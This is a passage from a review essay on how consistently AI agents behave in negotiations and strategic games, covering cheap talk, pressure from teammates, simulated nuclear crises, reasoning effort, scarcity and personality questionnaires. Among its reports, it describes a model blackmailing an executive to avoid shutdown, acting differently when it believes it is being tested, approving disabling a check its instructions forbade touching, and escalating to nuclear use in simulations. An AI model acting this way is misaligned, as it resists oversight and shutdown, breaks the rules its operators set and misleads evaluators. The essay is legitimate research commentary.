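The scaling experiment also used prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For every model, changing the scale had about twice as much effect in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive one, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. However, the Chinese and Arabic translations were flawed because they listed penalties but told the agents to maximise their reward. An agent that took this literally might have tried to collect the largest penalties, so differences involving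 these two languages may come from the changed task rather than the language.

### One sentence before each round

Letting agents talk first might make them more predictable. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tests this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played the four games in Table 7 for ten rounds under six framings: neutral, business, environmental, social, team and international relations. In half of the matches, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every round. Economists call such free, non-binding messages cheap talk. The experiment included 100 matches for each combination of model, game, framing and messaging condition, or 19,200 in total.

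Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and significantly increased it in 5.

Two models account for most of the fall. Without messages, Qwen switched 94.4 per cent of the time and Granite 91.7 per cent, whereas an agent that chose at random with fixed odds would switch at most half the time. Most of their runs alternated strictly between the two actions, even in the prisoner's delight, where one action is always better. These models may have tended not to repeat their last answer. If so, their play was poor but predictable, and the messages mainly disrupted that tendency. The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, improved by only 14.5 and 8.3 points.

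Only part of a message's effect comes from its content. When Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded matches, the other player's message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points, while unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. Messages also raised the share of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 points, depending on the game.

In other settings, messages can make conflict worse. When Cobben and colleagues added messages to their stories based on the game of chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 to 26 per cent. With binding contracts, the crash rate reached 38 per cent. When a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often went straight, which is the better reply as long as the other side does swerve.

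Steadier play within a match is not evidence that an agent behaves the same way across contexts, and neither is a smooth curve of average cooperation. For example, an agent might toss a coin every round to decide whether to cooperate, both with friends and with executives. It would switch moves half the time and cooperate at the same rate in both stories. If messages led it to cooperate in every round with friends and defect in every round with executives, its switching rate would fall from 50 per cent to zero, but the gap in cooperation between the two stories would grow from zero to 100 percentage points.

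Lorè and colleagues make the same distinction, and Lorè and Heydari concluded in an earlier study that messages reduce randomness but play can still settle differently in different contexts. Whether messages make play steadier also depends on the story. They made Gemma steadier in all four games under the neutral and business framings, but less steady in the stag hunt when the story was about social life or a team.

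## What changes when the circumstances change: pressure, deadlines, scarcity and testing

Rewording a dispute or letting the parties exchange free messages does not change the payoffs. A threat, deadline or shortage does change the likely outcome of each choice, so an agent that ignores it may be bargaining badly. A change in behavior under these conditions is therefore not in itself a sign of instability. It matters more whether the agent's behavior shifts in the same direction each time and whether that shift suits the new stakes.

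For a threat to walk out, a short formula gives the direction. Suppose an agent is holding out for a deal worth B, its counterpart insists on one worth A, and a walkout leaves W. If holding out leads to a walkout with probability w, it is the better choice when

(1 − w)B + wW > A, or equivalently w < (B − A)/(B − W)

If the research agent wants £70,000, marketing insists on £50,000 each, and a walkout would leave research with nothing, the agent should hold out as long as the chance of a walkout is below about 29 per cent (20,000/70,000). An agent that settles when a credible threat raises that chance from 10 to 40 per cent changes its behaviour for a good reason. One that settles after the first such threat but holds out after an identical second one is erratic. An agent that always settles when marketing sounds angry, even though a walkout is no more likely than before, is consistent but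 responds to a cue unrelated to the stakes.

### A teammate who threatens to leave

Sean Wu and colleagues tested responses to this kind of pressure in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. They ran 18 models on 30 tasks in which a model divides resources with a teammate, and told the model that the goal was their combined points. In the test version, the teammate pushes for its own split, tries to make the model feel guilty and threatens to leave. The teammate's lines are scripted, and software picks the next one based on how judge models label the model's last message. A run scores 1 if it ends in the deal with the highest combined value, 0.5 if the model holds firm without reaching that deal, and 0 if it gives in.

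Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did much worse with the pushy teammate than with an ordinary one. They found the best split in 100 per cent of runs when working alone with both sides' needs in view, 84 per cent with the ordinary teammate, and 14 per cent with the pushy one. They accepted the teammate's weaker offer in 6 per cent of runs with the ordinary teammate and 81 per cent with the pushy one. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99 per cent of the runs under pressure, so they weren't short of information.

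The negotiation over camping supplies illustrates what the models gave up. Claude Opus 5.5 learned that the other group valued water most and firewood second, and proposed a split worth 24 points to that group and 15 to its own. The other group's lead demanded a different split and said that otherwise each group would get 5 points, and Opus accommodated the demand. By the values the two had exchanged, the demanded split gave the other group 23 points and Opus's group 14, one point less for each than under Opus's proposal.

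Accepting the demanded split was right for an agent that took the threat of a walkout even slightly seriously, although the scoring rule gives that choice 0. The demanded split was worth 37 points in total, compared with 39 for the best split and 10 for a walkout. By the formula, holding out was better only if the chance of a walkout was below 2/29, or about 7 per cent. The script would have accepted the 39-point split if Opus had repeated it, but Opus had no way to know that.

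This defence doesn't cover every case. In another camping task, Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting proposed a 42-point split. After one flat refusal, it accepted the other lead's opening demand, worth 37 points, though nobody had threatened to leave yet. The test also combines insistence, guilt and a threat, and only the threat clearly changes the stakes. A version with the threat but no sick grandfather would help show which of them the models respond to.

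### Who gives in, and over what

The models differed a great deal under the same pressure.

Table 10. How six models responded to a pushy teammate (per cent of runs)

| Model | Best deal | Held firm without it | Gave in | Ended with no deal | Resisted unsafe pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 30 | 46 | 24 | 17 | 56 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22 | 35 | 43 | 25 | 86 |
| Grok 4.7 | 41 | 8 | 51 | 4 | 94 |
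| Gemini 4 Argon | 28 | 4 | 68 | 2 | 98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 6 | 81 | 0 | 97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 4 | 90 | 2 | 93 |

Each model took part in about 75 of these runs on average, so the gap between Nemotron and Opus is far too large to be chance. The last column comes from separate tasks in which a teammate repeatedly urges the model to take a shortcut that could cause harm. If models had a general tendency to give way, those that gave in most over resources should also have given in most over safety. The published figures for all 18 models suggest the reverse, with a correlation of about .5 between giving in over resources and resisting unsafe pressure. Without Nemotron the correlation falls to about .25, which still shows no sign of a general tendency to give way.

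The five flagship models resisted unsafe pressure in at least 93 per cent of runs, so they behaved much like the invented bottling-plant agent that gives way to colleagues but not on safety. All five showed this pattern, so it doesn't distinguish one from another. It may reflect how developers train leading models, though Wu and colleagues suggest this only for the resistance to unsafe pressure.

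In three of the failures, Opus approved switching off a faulty check in a puzzle app, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It refused every time when switching off a check could have hurt somebody, as with a food label that left out sesame. Opus seems to have been reacting to danger more than to the existence of a rule. That suits a plant manager worried about forklifts, but it would be less welcome to a manager who needs an agent to follow a rule that looks pointless.

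Conflict was also the only one of the benchmark's eight measures of teamwork that didn't rise with the others. The other seven correlated with each other at .59 or more, so models that were good at sharing information, for example, tended also to be good at taking initiative. The conflict score correlated with each of those seven at between −.43 and −.23. With 18 models, a correlation has to reach about .47 in either direction to rule out chance, and none of these does. The pattern is clearer in how the runs ended. Models with higher scores on the other measures gave in less than other models to an ordinary teammate (a correlation of −.61) and more to a pushy one (.53). The order of the models therefore seems to depend on how the teammate behaves, which is a serious problem for ranking agents by how accommodating they are in general.

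Models lost little by giving in. Under pressure, the flagship models made deals that kept about 95 per cent of the best possible combined points. Across all 18 models, deals kept 93 per cent when the model had given in and 90 per cent when it had held firm. Models that held firm more often also failed to reach a deal more often. If those runs count as zero points, models with high conflict scores do worse for their teams than models with low scores. The scores are good evidence of how readily a model yields, but they do not measure a company's losses.

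The two main judge models gave the same label to only 71 per cent of messages in the conflict tasks, and a third judge settled the rest, so some models may have received slightly different lines after similar replies. People also found these negotiations hard. Of the 13 real pairs whose dialogues Wu and colleagues turned into public tasks, only one reached the best joint deal, while the flagship models reached it in 24 per cent of their runs on the same tasks. But the people were bargaining for their own points, and the models were told to maximise the total.

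### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six crises, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for 21 games in all. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models didn't see. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

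Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its twelve games, the chance of all six falling in games with a deadline would have been about 3 per cent. However, the two reversals are not independent evidence, because GPT-5.2 won three of the four deadline games that Claude lost.

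A win also depends on what the opponent does, so a model's own actions are more informative. Payne recorded the most aggressive action each model took in each game. GPT-5.2's median rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons into forward positions) in open-ended games to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning) in games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended appearances and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median stayed at around 850 in both conditions, so GPT-5.2 went from much less aggressive than Claude to slightly more aggressive when there was a deadline.

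This looks like an if-then profile in which GPT-5.2 holds back unless time is running out. The pattern recurred in all four crises with deadlines, so it doesn't rest on a single odd game. But those crises also differed from the open-ended ones in what was at stake. The open-ended crises were a test of an alliance and two contests between a rising power and a declining one. In one crisis with a deadline, players were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat meant the end of their government and that "all options must be considered". A model that follows such instructions would escalate with or without a time limit.

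Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make deadlines the more likely cause. The race for mineral deposits is the best evidence for this view, because its description mentions no threat to the nation's survival. GPT-5.2's most aggressive actions there were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. This increase was smaller than in the crises whose descriptions urged nuclear action or mentioned national destruction. The race was also winner-takes-all, so the deadline wasn't the only pressure on the model.

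Incentives explain part of the change. If only winning counts, a player who is behind on the last turn has nothing to lose by gambling, because holding back means certain defeat. But the open-ended games also had a last turn, and the models knew it was turn 40. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance crisis, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, even though one had been losing territory throughout. That side had the same reason to gamble on turn 40 as a losing side has at a 15-turn deadline. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been responding to a deadline that the story made important, rather than to the end of the game.

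Payne sees strong parallels with the "strategic fingerprints" in his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which OpenAI's models were also the more cooperative ones. The models' reactions to time don't fit that parallel. In the earlier study, Google's model stopped cooperating when matches became short, while OpenAI's barely reacted. The two studies used different model versions and very different games, but a buyer who had relied on the older result would have expected the wrong model to change.

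A cleaner test would keep the dispute the same and vary only the time limit, or what the agent knows about it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) varies what the agent knows. Two agents bargain over a contract with several issues, under a strict time limit and without a clock. In one condition, they learn only the total time at the start and must judge from the conversation how much is left. In the other, they also receive the remaining time at every turn. The stakes are identical, so an agent that hurries only when it gets the updates needs reminders to adapt to the deadline. Such an agent can look well adapted in a test that prints the turn number and then miss a real deadline.

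### Why the same kind of agent yields in one study and never in the other

Eight of the 30 actions in the nuclear game were concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any of the 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne calls the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, and suggests that the models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

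The rules and the roles offer a simpler explanation. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, so collaboration could not produce a joint gain. A player that conceded while its rival pressed on would move closer to defeat. The crisis descriptions also included repeated warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite further challenges. In the camping negotiation, by contrast, the model's task was to maximise the combined total, and giving in reduced that total by about 5 per cent. An agent with no fixed leaning could yield in one setting and escalate in the other by following its instructions.

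Claude Sonnet 4 was the most successful hawk in the open-ended crises, while Claude Opus 5.5 was among the models that gave in most readily over camping supplies. This makes it hard to say that a developer's models are accommodating or combative in general. But the two studies tested different models, so the comparison can't establish that any single agent would behave both ways.

Claude's conduct also varied within the nuclear games, in a way that looks like deliberate strategy but may partly be an artefact of how the turns were sorted. Each turn, the players announced an action before choosing one privately. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but its mid-range actions were more aggressive than announced 70 per cent of the time, and its upper-range actions 60 per cent of the time. Payne interprets this as building trust while little was at stake and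 exploiting it later. However, sorting turns by the action taken tends to place those on which a player went further than announced in the more aggressive groups. Sorting them by the announcement, which comes first, would be a fairer test of whether Claude's announcements became less reliable as the stakes rose.

### More reasoning

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, so reasoning effort is a circumstance that a company can change without changing the model. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models that reason explicitly with related models that do not, using single-round games that they ran 100 times for each model.

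Table 11. Cooperation without and with explicit reasoning (per cent)

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every comparison, which fits the incentives of a single round, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude's cooperation hardly changed, while Google's model went from almost complete cooperation to almost none. Claude was the most cooperative and DeepSeek the least with or without reasoning, so part of the ranking held even though cooperation fell sharply overall.

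Most of these comparisons involve two separately trained models, so reasoning is not the only difference between them. Claude with and without extended thinking is closer to one agent under two settings, and it changed the least of the pairs that had room to change. Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself work through a chain of intermediate questions, and with 15 steps its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. However, GPT-4o wrote those questions, and in one of the examples the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which introduced a new goal as well as more reasoning.

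Reasoning did not make the models more selfish in every respect. Some of the games let a player pay to punish someone who had treated them or another person badly. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts, as one would expect of players trying to keep their money. DeepSeek's and Claude's punished less when they were the victim but more when someone else was. DeepSeek's reasoning model also demanded a larger minimum share in the ultimatum game, about 22 per cent of the money instead of 10, even though rejecting an offer left it with nothing.

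The models' cooperation also depended on their partners. When two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents played ten rounds of the public goods game together, GPT-4o started at about 95 per cent cooperation and o1 at about 20 per cent. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the gap between them had almost closed and the group's rate settled below 50 per cent. Someone who saw only the last round would have concluded that the two models had similar dispositions.

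More reasoning had a different effect on the pushy-teammate tasks. Wu and colleagues ran six models at their default and high reasoning settings, and all six got lower conflict scores at the high setting, by between 0.3 and 11.7 points. Opus gave in 96 per cent of the time at the high setting, up from 90 per cent at the default. When the researchers paired runs of the same task, the model gave in only at the high setting in 66 pairs and only at the default in 37. At the high setting, the same models were better at taking initiative and at noticing that a colleague was upset.

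Models that reasoned more kept more for themselves in the single-round games and yielded more to a teammate. A general tendency to be generous or selfish can't explain both. Reasoning may bring a model closer to whatever its task rewards, which is its own points in the prisoner's dilemma and the team's total in the negotiation, where a walkout would lose many points. But Argon gave in after one refusal at the high setting, which lost the team 5 points. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that reasoning makes models more attentive to their teammates, which helps when a teammate needs something and hurts when the teammate is pushing for a worse deal. Varying how many points a walkout loses would help to decide between the two explanations. An agent pursuing the reward should hold out more when a walkout loses few points, while an attentive one should yield about as often as before.

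### Scarcity

The best-known experiment on scarcity predates language-model agents. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied agents that learn by reinforcement, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring reward. Two agents moved around a small grid collecting apples, which reappeared some time after being taken. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival. Two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. This earned the shooter no reward directly but left it all the apples.

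The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire much more often when apples came back slowly. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Both responses fit the incentives, because agents can't gather while they shoot, so shooting is worthwhile only if they gain something from the rival's absence.

But Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each level of scarcity. Their experiment therefore shows that scarcity during training produces aggressive agents, not that a given agent becomes aggressive when supplies run short. An agent trained with plentiful apples might never have learned to shoot and might keep gathering peacefully when apples became scarce, while one trained in scarcity might keep shooting after they became plentiful. To find out, an experimenter would have to move trained agents from one condition to the other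 without further training. If the agents kept their old habits, their behaviour would be stable in a way that trait theorists would recognise, but badly suited to the new circumstances.

A second game in the same study gives a reason not to infer character from how such agents behave. Two "wolves" hunted a prey and earned more if both were nearby at the capture. Agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game but more cooperative in the hunt. Shooting a rival effectively and coordinating a hunt are both harder to learn than acting alone, so greater capacity made agents better at whichever behavior the game rewarded.

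Later in 2017 Julien Perolat, Leibo and colleagues put a larger group of agents into an orchard where apples grew back only if other apples remained nearby. The agents first learned to gather quickly and stripped the orchard. With more training they learned to use the beam to keep others away, and the apples lasted longer because fewer agents were gathering at once. Firing the beam can be aggression in one environment and a crude way of protecting a shared resource in another, so counting shots doesn't identify a conflict mode.

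Language models learn from text rather than by experiencing scarcity, and there is little direct evidence of how they respond to it. Li and Shirado noticed in preliminary trials that o1 cooperated somewhat more when players had more to share, which is consistent with the apple game. The mineral race in the nuclear simulation also involved a scarce resource, but there was no version with plentiful minerals for comparison. An experimenter could easily test the effect of scarcity by giving the research and marketing agents the same claims with budgets of £80,000, £100,000 and £130,000.

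### Believing that the case is real

An agent may also behave differently because it thinks nothing is at stake. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models in simulated companies whose plans conflicted with the models' own interests or assigned goals. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and found evidence of his affair. It could use this evidence to blackmail him, which would be an extreme form of the competing conflict mode.

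The researchers then asked the model to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. It read the same text in both cases. If the stated belief caused the difference, the measured rate of blackmail depends heavily on how convincing the scenario is. The same model would then blackmail in about 31 per cent of runs if it took the scenario to be real half the time, and in about 50 per cent if it did so nine times in ten.

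The belief may not have been the cause, however. Anthropic didn't assign it, so the runs in which the model called the situation real may have differed in other ways from the start. A model already reasoning towards blackmail might also treat the executive as real because that fits its reasoning. Later in 2025, Anthropic tried a more direct method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing activations associated with recognising an artificial scenario. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This supports a causal effect, though the tests concerned misconduct in general rather than disputes in particular.

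In the other experiments, even the direction of the bias is unclear. A model that treats a task as a possible safety test may be more likely to refuse an unsafe shortcut, so the rates of 93 per cent and above might be lower in ordinary use. A model that treats a nuclear crisis as a game may be less likely to avoid nuclear war. Wu and colleagues decided against giving their benchmark to people partly because people would know that a conflict task was only a test and how to get the best score. Models might also recognise this, but the flagship models still gave in four times out of five.

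To find out whether an agent acts differently when it suspects a test, an experimenter could take one dispute and randomly vary the details that make it look genuine, such as consistent dates, a long email history and colleagues who make irrelevant small talk. If the agent concedes equally often in the convincing and unconvincing versions, its behavior in the laboratory is a reasonable guide to its behavior at work. If the rates differ, the convincing version is the better guide. Asking the model what it believes is a weak way to find out, because the question itself raises the possibility of a test.

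## Do questionnaires and assigned personalities predict what an agent does in a dispute?

A questionnaire takes minutes, while a proper set of disputes takes thousands of runs. If an agent's answers predicted its conduct, the purchasing manager could interview her three agents instead of testing them. She might even be able to take any model and instruct it to be tough, rather than search for a suitable agent. Both shortcuts assume that descriptions of a model's character, whether the model writes them or is given them, predict what it does.

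### Steady answers that predict little

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave twelve models one questionnaire on the Big Five traits and another on self-control, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology experiments, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Models with instruction training gave steadier answers than those without it, with about 40 per cent less variation on the Big Five. But only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

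Chance alone should make about 5 per cent of the links between answers and behaviour significant, so the two probably weren't wholly unrelated. But the direction of a link was unpredictable. Qwen3 235B, a large open model, was the one clear exception, with 82 per cent of its links running in the same direction as in humans.

Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, comparing its runs under different prompts and randomness settings to see whether it acts more agreeably when it describes itself as more agreeable. The purchasing manager instead wants to know whether the model that calls itself the most agreeable of the three is also the most accommodating. Two studies from 2026, each with 25 models, address her question more directly.

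Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested whether models' questionnaire answers match the advice they give. They rewrote 155 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as advice, such as recommending that an upset person imagine the other side's feelings. From these they built 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks which of two actions to take. Each of 25 models rated its agreement with the statements and, separately, advised the users. The researchers compared the two using only scenarios that divided their human raters, so that obvious right answers wouldn't dominate the results. A model's ratings often failed to predict how its advice ranked against that of the other models. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive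 action more than half the time.

That last comparison is weak, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of impulsive advice. The failure to predict the models' rank order is more serious, though the models differed so little that there was not much order to predict. On scenarios that divided people evenly, ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83 per cent of the time, and repeated answers from a single model agreed more than 90 per cent of the time.

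In one scenario, a colleague is spreading lies about the user's work in an office that dislikes confrontation. Eight out of ten people favoured confronting the colleague at once, while Gemini 3 Flash advised letting it go. Of the five modes, this advice fits avoiding, but it concerns somebody else's conflict. A model that gives such advice may still bargain hard over a price itself.

The other study addresses a different possible reason the questionnaires fall short, which is that psychologists wrote them for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers fell into five factors (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), and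 each model's scores barely changed between administrations. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five qualities.

Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average, which means that a model in the upper half on a self-reported quality has a 53 per cent chance of being in the upper half of the human ratings. The ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have correlated with them at between .55 and .78, depending on the quality. The correlation was highest for verbosity (.40) and lowest for guardedness (−.14), even though guardedness was the quality the raters measured most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Within the questionnaire, direct questions about a tendency and short scenarios about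 the same tendency produced unrelated rankings of the models.

Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. The difference rests on one uncorrected test and could be a fluke. If it is real, a company that validated its questionnaire against a judge model would think the questionnaire worked, even though it only weakly matched people's ratings.

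None of the five factors is a conflict mode. Deference differs from accommodating because a high scorer mostly keeps to the request and withholds its opinion, which an agent can do without making any concessions. The result still makes human vocabulary a less likely explanation for the gap, and it agrees with the weak link Zhao and colleagues found between questionnaire answers and the way models plan and write.

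### Asking about a particular act

Broad traits predict behaviour weakly, so one alternative is to ask about the specific act. Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour holds that people's actions depend on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questions specify the act, its target, the context and the time. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47, while broad traits rarely correlate above .20.

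Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tried both kinds of question on eleven models. A broad item asks whether the model sees itself as cautious, and a specific one asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The study had four tasks:

- a card game in which turning over more cards risks a larger loss;
- a conformity test, in which the model answers a moral dilemma, reads a conflicting opinion and answers again;
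- an honesty test, in which the model states its confidence in factual answers and then reviews it;
- a test of implicit bias, in which the model pairs words with social groups.

The researchers tested each model under 54 conditions that varied the randomness, the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. For each model and task, they correlated the questionnaire answers with behaviour in the task across these conditions. They gave the questionnaire and the task sometimes in the same conversation and sometimes in separate ones.

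In a shared conversation, the specific questions predicted behavior about as well as they do with people. The average correlation was .40 without the bias task and .25 with it. For each of the three tasks other than the bias task, the best broad trait had a correlation of only .06 or .07. Of 88 tests of broad traits, three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

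Table 12. Correlations in Kocielnik and colleagues' four tasks

| Task | Answers and behaviour, one conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Answers across the two set-ups | Behaviour across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

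In separate conversations, the link between models' stated intentions and their behaviour mostly held for honesty but disappeared for conformity, so a model's stated intention to stand by its judgement no longer predicted whether it would. On the bias task the link was strong but reversed. Models paired words more stereotypically in the conditions in which they expressed a firmer intention to avoid bias, and this recurred in separate conversations. The answers on that task could help predict behaviour if the reversal was known, but taking them at face value would be worse than not asking.

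The models also varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of .75 across tasks in one conversation and .65 in separate ones. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from .72 to −.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a correlation of −.53 even in a shared conversation. Only two of the eleven models, Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

### A shared cause or an echo

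Suppose somebody asks the research agent whether it intends to hold out for the full £70,000. It says yes, and a minute later, in the same conversation, it holds out. This could happen in two quite different ways.

Shared cause: answer = T + e₁, and behaviour = T + e₂

Echo: behaviour = answer + e₃

T is a tendency to hold out that the agent brings to both occasions, and each e is whatever else affects the result. If there is a shared cause, the answer measures T and predicts the behaviour even when the negotiation takes place in a fresh conversation. If the agent is echoing, it acts consistently with its earlier "yes" because that "yes" is part of the text it continues from. A fresh conversation doesn't contain the "yes", so the answer no longer predicts the behaviour. Both accounts predict the same result in a shared conversation, so Kocielnik and colleagues had to separate the two.

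On this test, models' conformity seems to match their questionnaire answers because they copy those answers, while for honesty a shared cause seems more likely. For conformity, reading the questions might be enough to produce the match. The questionnaire came in two opposed versions, which for conformity asked about either independent judgement or deferring when uncertain, and Kocielnik and colleagues observed that models tend to adopt whichever policy they have just been asked to evaluate. An experimenter could separate this effect from copying by showing a model the questions with no answers, or with answers it never gave, and checking whether its behaviour still follows what it was shown.

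If removing the questionnaire only removed its influence on conformity, a model's behaviour in the two set-ups should be roughly uncorrelated. But for Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, the correlations were between −.89 and −.96, meaning that the conditions in which they conformed most in one set-up were those in which they conformed least in the other. Priming doesn't obviously explain such a neat reversal. The average correlation over all eleven models was near zero, so the other eight must have averaged about .5. Conformity was therefore moderately repeatable in some models and reversed in a few.

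A shared cause also need not be a stable trait. The separate conversations still had the same system prompt and randomness setting, so a prompt that made a model more careful could raise both the care it reported and the care it showed. A different prompt would remove that shared cause. All these correlations also compare a model with itself under different settings. Kocielnik and colleagues do report that differences between models in self-report go along with differences in behaviour, and they suggest using self-reports to choose between models. Contreras tested that more directly, with human raters and more than twice as many models, and found almost no relationship, so the purchasing manager shouldn't rely on self-reports to choose a model.

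None of the four tasks is a negotiation. The conformity test comes closest, because another party disagrees with the model, which either gives way or doesn't. But the model has nothing at stake and no assigned goal, and the dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model that changes its mind may have been persuaded rather than pressured. A real test would be to ask an agent whether it will accept less than £60,000 if marketing threatens to go to the finance director, and then run that dispute in a separate conversation. I would expect the specific question to predict the agent's behaviour better than a personality questionnaire there as well, but none of the studies here tested this.

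If an agent tends to act on what it has already written, a company could steer it by having it write down the lowest offer it will accept before the other side's first message arrives. The company would still have to test whether the agent kept to that limit under pressure.

### Personalities on instruction

Assigning a personality in the prompt has had discouraging results outside disputes, though it seems more promising than using a questionnaire because the experimenter knows what the agent is supposed to be. When Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable but gave way to a conflicting opinion no more often than before. Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models 30 character descriptions that differed in occupation, background and personality. The models' self-reports became steadier in three quarters of the combinations of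 model and task. However, some models had lost the link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations, and the descriptions did not restore it in any of them.

Assigned personalities affect both how agents behave in disputes and how well they score. In the 2026 study by Kwon and colleagues, copies of the same model argued with each other over a sports jersey, and agents prompted to be more agreeable scored lower in all three models. Each extra unit of agreeableness lowered the score by 2.5 to 4.5 points. Agreeable agents running on GPT-4o mini and Claude were also less likely to answer a calm message with a threat or an appeal to their rights. In the 248 human disputes, no trait predicted the score. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer, but this pattern did not appear in any of the models.

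Kwon and colleagues take this as a warning against using prompted models as stand-ins for people, which seems right. It is less clear that the models express personality too strongly. A person's agreeableness score roughly measures a weak influence on their behavior, whereas an instruction to be "very" cooperative stays in the model's prompt throughout the dispute. An actor told to play a very cooperative buyer would probably concede more than an ordinary buyer who ticks "cooperative" on a form. It would be fairer to compare the models with people playing assigned characters.

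Part of the effect on scores may also come from the experiment's set-up. An agent's score depended on how much it valued each issue, and the researchers made agreeable agents care more about the apology, because agreeable people do. Two agents who bargained identically could therefore get different scores. The results on threats are less affected, since they come from what the agents wrote.

Whether an agent was the buyer or the seller affected its score far more than a one-unit change in agreeableness. With GPT-4o mini, sellers scored about 34 points more than buyers, while with Claude, buyers scored about 24 points more than sellers. Human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. A company choosing between these two models would want to know whether its agent will be buying or selling before it considers what personality to assign. Because each model played against itself,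 these scores can't show whether Claude is a strong buyer or a weak seller.

The earlier study by Kwon and colleagues, from 2025, gave four models personalities matched to the same human participants, but the models still walked out of talks at vastly different rates. Claude almost never walked out, even though it was the angriest of the four and expressed more than twice as much anger as people did, so an angry tone did not predict whether a model would break off talks. In the 2026 study, too, the mix of tactics varied little with the assigned traits and a good deal with the model. GPT-4o mini escalated readily, while Claude usually calmed things down.

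### Words and concessions

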